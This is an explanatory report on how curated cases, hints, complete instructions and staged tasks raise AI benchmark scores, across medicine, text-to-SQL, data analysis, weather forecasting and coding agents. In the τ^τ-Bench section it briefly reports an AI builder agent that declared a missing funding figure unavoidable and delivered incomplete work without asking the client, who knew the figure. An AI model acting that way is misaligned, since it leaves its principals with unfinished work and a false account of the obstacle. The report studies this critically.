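A randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 tested language models with real people. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier, ran it with colleagues at the University of Oxford. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in Britain had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either one of three models released in spring 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they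 liked, such as a search engine.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the written scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5 | Under 44.2 |

People who used chatbots did no better than those who used a source of their own choice. A company could truthfully have advertised the 94.9 per cent figure, even though a customer would have had about a one-in-three chance of benefiting from it.

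Poor descriptions account for only some of that 60-point gap. People often left out details that the model needed, but they also failed to include relevant conditions in their answers after the model had mentioned them. A benchmark that gives the model a finished vignette and grades the model's own reply captures neither problem.

The trial differed from real life in ways that could have biased the result in either direction. The participants weren't ill, so they had less reason to take care, but they could read a doctor's account of their symptoms, while a sick person has to notice which symptoms matter. The models are more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. That is worth testing with people, because simulated patients did not predict the failures the Oxford team saw with human ones. CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic, which use simulated patients, may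 therefore underestimate how much the preparation raises scores.

### Real medical records

Hospital records are another alternative to vignettes. Staff write them in a hurry for their own use, and they contain abbreviations, repetition and irrelevant facts. BRIDGE, a 2025 benchmark, tested 52 models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. Results varied widely with the language, medical specialty and type of task. Many of the tasks involve extracting facts or assigning codes, so comparing these scores with scores for diagnosing vignettes can't show how much tidy writing raises performance.

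*Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on notes from 10,000 randomly selected emergency department visits. The models had to recommend whether to admit the patient, order a scan or give antibiotics. On average, GPT-4-turbo, released in November 2023, was 8 per cent less accurate than a trainee doctor, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo was 24 per cent less accurate.

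The most important evidence on the other side comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital and took text directly from their health records, so nobody wrote these cases for a test. But the researchers did choose to cut each record off at three points, which were the first assessment on arrival (triage), the emergency doctor's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

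At each point, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and two experienced hospital doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told whether a doctor or the model had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The table gives the share of the 76 cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the patient's visit | o1 (%) | First doctor (%) | Second doctor (%) |
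|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

o1 led the doctors by 12 and 17 points at triage, where the record contained the least, and by only 3 and 12 at admission. If it had depended on someone tidying the case first, its lead should have been smallest at triage. For this task, the results support Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, who said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

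The same table shows that o1's score rose by 14.5 points between triage and admission, as staff examined the patients, ordered tests and wrote down what they found. The two doctors' scores rose by 24 and 20 points, so the staff's work helped them more than it helped the model. A comparison between a model and doctors can be fair even when the scores depend on this kind of preparation, provided that both receive the same material.

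The two doctors had less to work with than a doctor normally has, because they couldn't look at the patient or ask questions. Brodeur and colleagues stress that their study covers only text. A nurse or doctor had to notice that someone was pale or in pain, and record it, before o1 could use the fact. The result is strong evidence of how well o1 reads emergency records, but very little evidence of how it would do alone with a patient.

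The choice of patients also narrowed the test. Every case had a record at the admission stage, so all 76 patients must have been ill enough to stay in hospital. The test left out the many people whom an emergency department examines and sends home, so it didn't cover recognising when nothing serious is wrong. The grading was also rough, as the two graders gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists.

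An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported 79 emergency cases, on which o1 scored 65.8, 69.6 and 79.7 per cent. The published version has three fewer cases, all scores are slightly higher, and the title no longer describes the performance as superhuman.

Most of the paper's other experiments used prepared cases. On six vignettes that already included the history, examination and test results, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model from September 2024, earned a median of 97 per cent of the available marks. Doctors using their usual reference sources had earned 74 per cent, although with so few cases that difference could be chance. The gap between o1-preview's 97 per cent and o1's 67 per cent at triage doesn't measure the effect of curation, because the cases, the marking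 and the model were all different. But the researchers warn that results on cases cleaned up by clinicians may overstate how well models handle ordinary records.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* but objected to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model's task was to suggest diagnoses as a second opinion. Emergency doctors spend much of their effort on other decisions, such as who needs treatment first and who can safely go home. Williams and colleagues tested something closer to those decisions, and Brodeur's results don't overturn theirs, since both the task and the models differ. Nobody has shown whether o1's advantage in naming diseases would carry over to those decisions,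 and Brodeur and colleagues call for trials that follow patients during their care to find out.

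## Cleaning data and supplying background facts

Hospital staff write patient records for colleagues to use. Company accounts and scientific measurements often come with much less explanation, so an analyst has to work out what they mean before analyzing them.

Suppose a manager asks which region lost the most sales last year. The analyst has to find the right files among hundreds, some of which are old copies. One file gives amounts in dollars and another in thousands of euros. One has "North West" where another has "NW". Some cells are empty, and others contain 999 because the old software didn't allow empty cells. A column called `st_cd` holds a code for each order, and only someone in accounts knows that code 4 means the customer returned the goods. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a believable but false answer.

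Most benchmarks start after much of the data preparation is done. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) compared seven earlier data science benchmarks. All seven covered analysis and modelling, but only four covered data cleaning, three required combining files, and none required the system to find the data.

### How a question becomes a query

A database is a set of tables with named columns, which analysts usually query in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system takes a question in ordinary English and writes the SQL query. It has to choose the tables and columns, match the question's words to the values stored there, and work out the calculation. For example, to answer a question about "state special schools", the system may need to find out that the database records them as "SSS". The benchmark runs both the system's query and a reference query written by people, and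 marks the answer correct if they return the same result.

Spider, a benchmark from 2018, has about 10,000 questions on 200 databases, which average only about 2,000 rows. Its questions and column names are clear, so a system has little to interpret. The best score rose from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 85.3 per cent by 2023.

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, whose databases average 549,000 rows and keep some of their original messy data. One stores salaries as text with a currency sign and commas, which a query must remove before it can calculate an average. But BIRD also supplies written hints with the facts a question needs. The team recorded the outside knowledge used to write each reference query, so a hint covers what that answer requires and little else. A model gets similar help when a radiologist describes a scan after learning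 the diagnosis.

If a reference query returned nothing, experts also changed the question's conditions until the query returned a result. A system tested on BIRD therefore never has to recognise that the database contains no answer.

### One question with and without its hint

Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, give an example from BIRD about schools in Alameda County, California. The question asks for the highest "eligible free rate" among them. The hint explains that this rate is the free meal count divided by enrolment. In simplified form, the query is:

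```
SELECT MAX(free_meal_count / enrolment)
FROM school_meals
WHERE county = 'Alameda'
```

With the hint, the system only has to find the table, filter it to one county and take the highest value. Without it, the system has to infer that "free" refers to meals, which the question doesn't mention, and that the rate is a share of enrolled pupils. A school with 900 eligible pupils out of 3,000 has a higher count but a lower rate than one with 90 out of 100.

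A careful analyst could probably work this out by looking through the columns. Other facts may not be in the database. One BIRD question depends on a bank's rule that only an account's owner can take out a loan, and an analyst could not discover that rule by writing better queries.

Li and colleagues tested both GPT-4 and a group of data engineers and database students with and without the hints:

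| Who answered | Without hints (%) | With hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 54.9 |
| People | 72.4 | 93.0 |

The hints raised the scores of both the people and GPT-4 by about 20 points. They eliminated three-quarters of the people's mistakes but less than a third of GPT-4's, which suggests that the people mostly lacked facts, while GPT-4 also had trouble using them. The human result is a good argument for supplying hints, because without them a test partly measures whether someone happens to know a bank's rules. But a company that installs a text-to-SQL system has to write those rules down itself, and the score with hints doesn't reflect that work.

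BIRD's makers are open about the hints. The benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, labels scores that used them "Oracle Knowledge". In 2024 it listed one IBM system at 67.9 per cent with hints and 57.1 per cent without. Few developers report both scores. Nan and colleagues found scores without hints for only five of the 52 methods on the leaderboard, and the best of those five ranked 33rd.

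Some of the dependence on hints comes from training. CodeS-7B, a small model trained with the hints, scored 57.2 per cent when it had them. When Nan and colleagues tested it without the leaked answers, it scored 41.7 per cent, while a version trained without hints scored 45.0. The first model's drop of over 15 points therefore exaggerates how much the missing facts would lower the score of a system trained without hints.

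Software can also look for the facts. DIVER searches the database for column descriptions and stored values, then writes its own hints. These raised GPT-4o's score on BIRD from 32.1 to 43.0 per cent. DIVER's longer hints lowered another GPT-4o system's score from 82.9 to 79.4 on Spider, whose questions rarely need outside facts, but raised it from 55.9 to 69.3 on a version of Spider that requires domain knowledge.

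Human hints can also be wrong. *SEED* (2025) found flaws in the hints for about 7 per cent of BIRD's development questions. One hint gave the search value as "restricted" when the database had "Restricted", and a mismatch in capitalisation can make a query return nothing.

### Database scores in 2026

BIRD scores have risen well above GPT-4's 54.9 per cent. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a top leaderboard score of 82 per cent in August 2026 and said that leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 could score in the mid-80s. They also trained a smaller model on expert-checked questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that this model reached human-level accuracy on corrected BIRD questions. The human score it matched, 93 per cent, came from people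 who had the hints and answered BIRD's original test questions.

Supplying the hints is still normal practice. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), an October study, passed them to GPT-5.1. The old gap of 10 to 20 points between scores with and without hints may have shrunk as models became better at exploring a database themselves, so it would be useful to know how the best 2026 systems do without hints.

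Errors in the benchmarks make all these scores harder to interpret. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues) found errors in more than half of the questions in a small version of BIRD. Correcting a set of BIRD questions produced relative changes of −7 to +31 per cent in systems' scores and moved some systems by up to nine places in the ranking. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) audited apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and a third test, and traced more than two-thirds of them to faulty reference answers.

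Spider 2.0, which Fangyu Lei and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests systems on company-sized databases, often with more than 1,000 columns. A system may have to read documentation and write several long queries for one task. An agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 per cent of the tasks, when the best scores were 91.2 per cent on Spider and 73.0 per cent on BIRD. The tasks also required harder queries, so the lack of preparation explains only part of the difference. Scores on Spider 2.0 have since risen far above the original figure, but Jin and colleagues found errors in more than 60 per cent of the questions in one version, so a high score on that version may partly reflect agreement with wrong answers.

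### Whole data projects

Even a hard database question specifies which database to use. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) tested a program that chooses the tables needed for a question. Its F1 score averaged 95.8 per cent on BIRD's clean databases, and the paper concludes that such small, curated collections can't test how well a system finds data at scale.

KramaBench requires the system to find the relevant files itself. Its 104 tasks cover fields such as astronomy and law, and for each task the system gets all the files for that field (1,556 in astronomy). In one task, the system must work out how often bacteria exceeded the safe level at a Massachusetts beach in the summer of 2016. It has to notice that an "M" among the measurements means a missing value, then fill the gap using figures from other years.

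The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 55.8 per cent on whole tasks, compared with 76.8 per cent for nine data-science practitioners. Giving the agent only the right files raised its score to 60.7 per cent. Human help with finding files made a much bigger difference to a system that searched badly. A simpler program using OpenAI's o3, which received a sample of each file and couldn't go back for more, rose from 25.0 to 43.7 per cent overall and from 9 to 61 per cent on the legal tasks.

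When given the steps one at a time, the o3 program answered 22 per cent of them correctly, slightly less than its score on whole tasks. It can reach a final answer using different steps, and some steps are difficult on their own. For example, "How many beaches are there?" is harder than it sounds because the "Beach Name" column combines the beach with the spot where someone took the sample, so one beach can appear under several names.

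The whole-task scores may depend on background facts that the models already knew. When Lai and colleagues disguised the data, for instance by replacing real place names with invented ones, the best agent's score fell from 55.8 to 12.8 per cent. The experiment can't show whether the agent had been recalling published answers or using ordinary knowledge of places, which an analyst would legitimately use to interpret a table.

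*SANA* (Wijaya, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each kind of help contributes on 83 of the KramaBench tasks. GPT-5 mini scored 66.3 per cent with ordinary tools. It scored 90.4 per cent with a correct plan, a search tool that returned only relevant files, and an analysis tool that supplied the right intermediate answer whenever the agent asked for the right calculation. Replacing only the ideal analysis tool with an ordinary one lowered the score by 14.5 points. Replacing only the correct plan with ordinary planning lowered it by 1.2 points, and replacing only the ideal search tool did not change it.

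Those separate losses add up to about 16 points, but removing all the help at once lowered the score by 24. Part of the gap may be chance, since one task is worth 1.2 points. Agents may also be able to recover from a poor search when the analysis is perfect, but not when both are unreliable. The help also narrowed GPT-5 mini's lead over the smaller GPT-5.4 nano from 8.5 points to 2.5.

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working desktop computer and 275 tasks, from retrieving data to training models and drawing charts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7 per cent of the tasks, while three people averaged 85.1 per cent. Claude completed 63.9 per cent of the single-stage tasks and 51.2 per cent of the multi-stage tasks, although the stages in the multi-stage tasks may also have been harder.

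The test covers much more of an analyst's job than a database question does, but people still prepared the starting point. They installed the software, and set-up scripts created folders, retrieved datasets and opened programs where a task needed it. Many of the datasets came from public collections, where the team favoured popular, highly rated files, which are probably tidier and better documented than a typical company's records.

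### Starting data for weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, software does most of the cleaning. Satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations measure the atmosphere unevenly, and some of their readings are wrong. A forecasting centre combines the readings with its own latest short-range forecast to estimate the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity across a global grid. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation and the resulting estimate an analysis. Starting from the analysis, a physical model solves equations for how the atmosphere will change.

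GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, replaces only the last step. It takes two global pictures six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats this until the forecast reaches ten days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, the leading physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time that Lam and colleagues tested.

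Starting GraphCast from an analysis was fair, because HRES starts from one too and the researchers wanted to compare the forecasting step. They also had to keep the prepared data from giving GraphCast an unfair advantage. Its starting data came from ERA5, a historical record that the European centre reconstructed using observations from before and after each moment. Some of that data drew on observations made up to nine hours after the forecast's starting time, so the researchers used starting times with a shorter look-ahead, similar to that of HRES.

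But the result doesn't show that AI has replaced the older system. The physical model's short forecasts go into every analysis, so GraphCast would lose its usual source of starting data if the centre switched that model off. GraphCast also learned to forecast from decades of ERA5 data.

Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen, Stratis Markou and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, comes much closer to replacing the whole process. It takes observations, builds its own starting picture and produces forecasts for the globe and for individual weather stations. Its global forecasts beat GFS, the main American physical system, for several variables and forecast times. However, its grid points were 1.5 degrees apart, compared with 0.25 for GraphCast, and GFS is generally less accurate than HRES. GraphCast therefore has the stronger result for forecasting from a good starting picture, but Aardvark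 is better evidence that a learned system can forecast without being given one. Aardvark still used ERA5 in training, and some of its observations came from archives that meteorologists had already checked for errors.

The argument about human preparation applies here too, since GraphCast's score depends on work done outside GraphCast, but it matters less in practice. Assimilation software runs several times a day without access to tomorrow's weather, whereas someone who writes a BIRD hint has seen the answer and would have to write another hint for the next question. A forecasting centre that already runs the software can reasonably count it as part of its system, just as a company can if it installs DIVER along with its language model. The European centre did this when it put its own learned model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025, running it alongside the physical model and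 starting both from the same kind of analysis.

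## Writing complete instructions

A forecasting system gets the same well-defined job several times a day, but people who ask a chatbot or a coding agent for help often haven't decided exactly what they want. They settle the goal, the limits and the standard of success as they react to the responses. A benchmark can't easily allow this because it has to grade every system the same way. Its designers therefore write instructions complete enough that a competent reader should be able to pass.

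A task is underspecified when its instructions leave out something needed to satisfy the grader or the user. Most requests that people type into AI systems are probably underspecified.

### One coding request in two forms

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) list the requirements of a task on qutebrowser, an open-source web browser. In condensed form, the full instructions come to something like this:

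> Add a function called `parse_duration` to `qutebrowser/utils/utils.py`. It takes a duration as text and returns milliseconds. Treat a plain whole number as seconds, so "60" gives 60000. Accept hours, minutes and seconds in any order. Return −1 if the value is negative or fractional.

A developer working with an agent might type only "let people enter delays like 1m30s". A programmer could reasonably give the function a different name, read "60" as 60 milliseconds, or report an error for a negative number instead of returning −1. Any of these choices could fail the benchmark's tests. In ordinary work, the developer would say that a plain number should mean seconds and have the correction a minute later.

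For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI discarded tasks with unclear descriptions. SWE-Bench Pro instead added lists of requirements to the original issue text, along with interfaces, which specify the functions that the tests will call. This should prevent agents from failing because they weren't given a function's name, but OpenAI's audit still found about 30 per cent of the tasks broken.

The additions also do some of the engineer's work by specifying where in the code the change belongs, how to divide it into functions and which unusual inputs to handle. Raghavendra and colleagues give the example of a SWE-Bench Pro task about importing authors into the book catalogue Open Library. Two agents got only a brief description, explored the code and each wrote a plan, which another model scored against a list of the full requirements. GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored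 19 because it missed several rules about merging records and handling conflicts. GPT-5.5 had also written the list, which may have favoured its plan. Still, the benchmark's normal instructions would have given both agents everything on the list and hidden most of this difference.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model gets every detail, but over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into short pieces. In one, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first message of the split version asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. A small language model plays the user and reveals at most one more piece in each message. The right answer is five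 hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, but a model that answers before it gets the melting rate would give three.

Fifteen models from 2024 and early 2025 attempted the instructions ten times in each of three forms. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the full instructions:

| Task | Full instruction | All the pieces in one list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
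| Writing code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Querying a database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calling software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Describing a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summarising documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

On average, the models scored 39 per cent lower when the pieces of an instruction arrived separately than when they received the full instruction. The paper also describes this as a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, but its detailed results don't support the 90, since no model averaged more than 79 across the six tasks. Rewording explains little of the loss, because the models kept 95 per cent of their original scores when they received all the pieces in one list.

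The models often answered too early, guessed the missing information, and then built on their own wrong answers. This reduced their consistency more than their ability. Their scores in the best tenth of attempts fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

The experiment made the task harder by not warning the models that more details would follow, and by giving them one detail at a time when real users often give several. But the split version also gave a model several chances, because the conversation ended as soon as any answer was correct. The number of pieces seems to matter little, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable in a smaller test even when the instruction came in two parts.

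Repeating all the instructions at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 per cent with full instructions, 59.1 when they came in separate pieces, and 76.6 when the user finished by restating all the pieces in one message. That last message contained everything the model needed, but its earlier answers were still in the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting a model's earlier answers restored part of the lost accuracy on split maths problems. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to hold back its answer until it had the details raised its score on split instructions from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from behaviour that developers could train out of models.

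The loss had not disappeared by September 2026. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison on five models and found losses ranging from 14 points for Luna to 22 for Qwen. GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19 points, only about five more than Luna. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on factual questions. Their average F1 fell 17 per cent, from 0.230 to 0.190, and a gap remained when the systems could look up documents.

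### Instructions with facts left out

In Laban's experiment, the missing details were always supplied eventually, but developers who use coding agents often never supply them. In 2025, Spandan Garg and colleagues used patterns from real sessions to rewrite SWE-bench tasks as the kind of request developers type. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) write in *RealSWE* that this rewriting changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the scores, so they set out to separate the effects.

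Kim and colleagues first compared 718 opening requests from real coding sessions with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88 per cent of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link or a date. Only 7 per cent of the benchmark descriptions were that bare. They then used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real requests, and left the grading tests unchanged.

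All seven models tested did worse, by an average of 6.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9 to 45.9 per cent, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, fell from 34.1 to 30.1 per cent. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second.

Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on requests for new features. In the bug reports, a description of what the software should do instead mattered far more than any other information. Leaving it out lowered the scores of the four models in this part of the study by 8 points on average. Leaving out the steps that trigger the bug or details of the user's computer had no measurable effect, and neither did casual wording. An agent can presumably find the fault behind many bugs by reading the code, but it can't tell from the code which of two sensible behaviours the developer wants.

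The 6.4 points could be too high or too low. Kim and colleagues could use only tasks whose original descriptions contained every kind of information they wanted to remove, about a third of the total, so the removal may have hurt these agents more than it would on a typical task. Some of the new failures may also have come from reasonable readings of a shorter request, as when a programmer picks another function name. The study did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

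OpenAI ran a similar test on office work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks, and each task went through about five human reviews. The finished prompts give the full context, which the team acknowledges often takes effort to work out in real life. In one experiment, they cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length by leaving out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and details of the expected format. Expert graders found GPT-5's work worse on the shorter prompts, and the model struggled especially to work out the missing context. The experiment tested only one model on an early version of the tasks. Someone who worked in the office would also have known some of the missing context, such as which spreadsheet the finance team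 trusts.

### Making the agent find the requirements

Raghavendra and colleagues took 75 demanding coding tasks, 25 of them from SWE-Bench Pro, and had a language model play a terse senior developer who gave the agent a vague request. The simulated developer then inspected the agent's code, raised objections, and added requirements a few at a time. On the same grading tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 per cent of the tasks with full instructions and 26.7 per cent with the simulated developer. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0 to 24.7 per cent.

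Failure to discover the requirements explains only a small part of this. By the end, both agents' code addressed more than 90 per cent of the goals on average. In a review of 287 failures, a third of the causes identified were plain technical mistakes, and another third were requirements the agent had been told earlier and forgotten. About 12 per cent were flaws in the test, because the simulated developer had never mentioned the requirement. With a complete written instruction, the agent does not have to ask for requirements or keep track of a long discussion.

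*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a larger job, building a customer-service agent for a business. The builder has to piece together the company's rules from handbooks, emails, spreadsheets and recorded calls. In some tasks, a simulated client has another 20 to 25 requirements that are not in any of these sources. The builder's score is the finished agent's success rate with simulated customers, minus a penalty for overspending.

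Claude Opus 5 did best, with 23.9 per cent over 53 tasks, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.0 per cent. An expert working with a model built reference agents that scored 82.2 per cent. That expert was one of the benchmark's authors and worked from the correct requirements, so the score is weak evidence of how an ordinary engineer would do. The gap between the models and the reference agents also reflects design skill. In one telecom test, one line of advice about how to structure the agent raised the score from 31 to 67 per cent.

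Still, the builders made little effort to find things out. Each had about 1,700 files of banking records available but opened fewer than 80 and relied on keyword searches for the rest. Questions to the client made up 0.3 per cent of their actions. One builder searched three times for a memo that set a minimum funding amount, decided the gap was unavoidable, and delivered its work without the amount. The client would have supplied the figure, $2,500, if asked.

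On the tasks with a client, builders that asked no questions averaged 0.16, and those that asked four or more averaged 0.50. The questions may not have caused all of that difference, because better builders may ask more and the tasks vary widely in difficulty. Opus 5 scored 72.8 per cent on retail and 5.9 per cent on banking. Even this test is tidier than a real project, because Shi and colleagues made sure that every fact the builder needed was either in the records or known to the client.

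*JarvisBench*, by Chen and Chen (2026), covers decisions that belong to the user, so no record could settle them. For example, an agent organising a conference might find that only two venues are free, one over budget and the other too small for all the guests. The organiser's instructions left this choice out because nobody knew it would come up. In JarvisBench, a second model watches the working agent, decides when to consult a simulated user, and passes the answer to the agent.

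Working alone, six models scored between 51 and 59 out of 100 on the 20 single-agent tasks. The best result with user input was 83.1, up from 59.0, from Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the go-between. On ten projects that needed several agents, the same pair scored 80.8, up from 52.6. They asked the user only 0.7 questions per single-agent task and one per multi-agent project. Some of the gain came from the grading method, which gives marks for matching the user's decision, because agents working alone couldn't ask what that decision was. But GPT-5.6 Sol as the working agent gained only 4.9 points on the single-agent tasks, so access to the user didn't guarantee a large improvement.

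### Comparisons with people

A person given a vague request would also fail if the test forbade questions, as with the vague SWE-bench issues. RealSWE and GDPval's shortened prompts measure how well a model copes without certain facts, but they can't show that it copes worse than a person would.

A fair comparison would give a person and an agent the same vague request and let both question the same user. None of these studies did that, so they don't show how far agents trail people at finding out what someone wants. But the objection doesn't make the full-instruction score any more useful to a buyer whose staff won't write full instructions.

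Such a comparison would also need a realistic user, and language models may be too helpful in that role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, an earlier test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer led to higher scores than people did. A person might open by asking for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated customer in effect prepares the input by giving her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase.

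Even the people had an advantage over many real customers, because they worked from a written description of what they wanted.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can overstate or understate how well an agent does with real people. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. The team then chose 18 tasks according to how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, and gave them to real people. The agent's success rate with Americans was 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five in simulation, and 30.8 per cent on tasks where it had failed all five times.

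The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent will fail some tasks five times through bad luck, just as bad luck accounts for some of the questions kept for Humanity's Last Exam. Luck explains the first result less easily. The agent averaged about 68 per cent over all the tasks, so repeating tasks that had scored 60 should, if anything, have raised the figure. Each group contained only three tasks, though. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4 per cent) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6 per cent), a difference that a score from one simulated customer would not show.

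Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to coding, where the size of the effect is unknown. Raghavendra and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 with different simulated developers. It solved 22.7 per cent of the tasks with the terse developer, 29.3 per cent with a more forthcoming one, and 30.7 per cent when a different model played the terse developer. All three scores are at least 20 percentage points below its score with full instructions.

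## Dividing a job into steps for the agent

An agent with complete instructions still has to decide what to do first, when a step is finished, and whether an earlier mistake has made a later result wrong. Benchmark designers often make those decisions for the agent by giving it one stage of a project at a time.

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much dividing a job into steps helps an agent on a real scientific analysis.

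### From fly videos to a statistical result

The analysis comes from research on how the brain controls behaviour. Scientists breed fruit flies in which light changes the activity of particular nerve cells, film them, and check whether the light alters how they walk. Getting from the video to an answer takes seven stages:

1. Body tracking follows each fly through the video without confusing it with its neighbours.
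2. Registration puts all the tracks into one coordinate system and cleans up the gaps.
3. Keypoint tracking locates 21 points on each fly, such as the tips of its legs.
4. Feature computation uses supplied equations to calculate measures such as speed.
5. Walking classification labels each frame according to whether the fly is walking forward.
6. Gait segmentation separates the moments when each foot is on the ground from those when it is in the air.
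7. Statistical comparison tests whether the light changed how long the feet stay down, in ten genetically different groups of flies.

The agent had to write a program for each stage. It usually worked from three recordings, and the researchers then ran its program on a full set of 44. To pass, the program had to come close to the scientists' own. The walking classifier, for example, had to be at least 95 per cent as accurate as theirs, and the final statistics had to match their conclusions for all ten groups.

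Two agents attempted the job, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each made three attempts at each stage separately, three at the whole job with all seven stages described, and three at the whole job with only the scientific goal. The table combines the two agents' attempts. In the whole-job attempts, the researchers could score feature computation and gait segmentation only after substituting correct body tracks, so the whole-job figures for those two stages are based on the substituted tracks.

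| Stage | Passes when tested alone | Passes within the whole job, with every stage described |
|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Registration | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Keypoint tracking | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Feature computation | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Walking classification | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Gait segmentation | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Statistical comparison | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The agents also failed the statistical comparison all six times when given only the goal. Describing the stages made almost no difference. Claude Code was right on an average of 4.7 of the ten groups either way, and Codex on 3.0 with the descriptions and 2.3 without. In the 12 whole-job attempts, the agents detected one real effect out of a possible 48, which implies that four of the ten groups had a real effect. A program that always answered "no effect" would then have been right on six groups, more than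 either agent averaged.

Agents given only the goal tended to merge stages or replace them with cruder ones, and the run that merged the most got only one group right. But agents given a full plan did no better on the final stage, so Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was carrying out the stages, not planning them. In the KramaBench experiments on data analysis, a correct plan also raised scores by only about one percentage point.

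The decline in the separate stages is harder to explain. The researchers scored registration, keypoint tracking and walking classification independently, so errors elsewhere in the job couldn't affect them, but all three still got worse. Multiplying the single-stage results gives each agent a two-in-three chance of passing all three in the same run, yet none of the six runs did. The same method correctly predicts zero passes for the complete job, but only because neither agent ever passed body tracking or gait segmentation.

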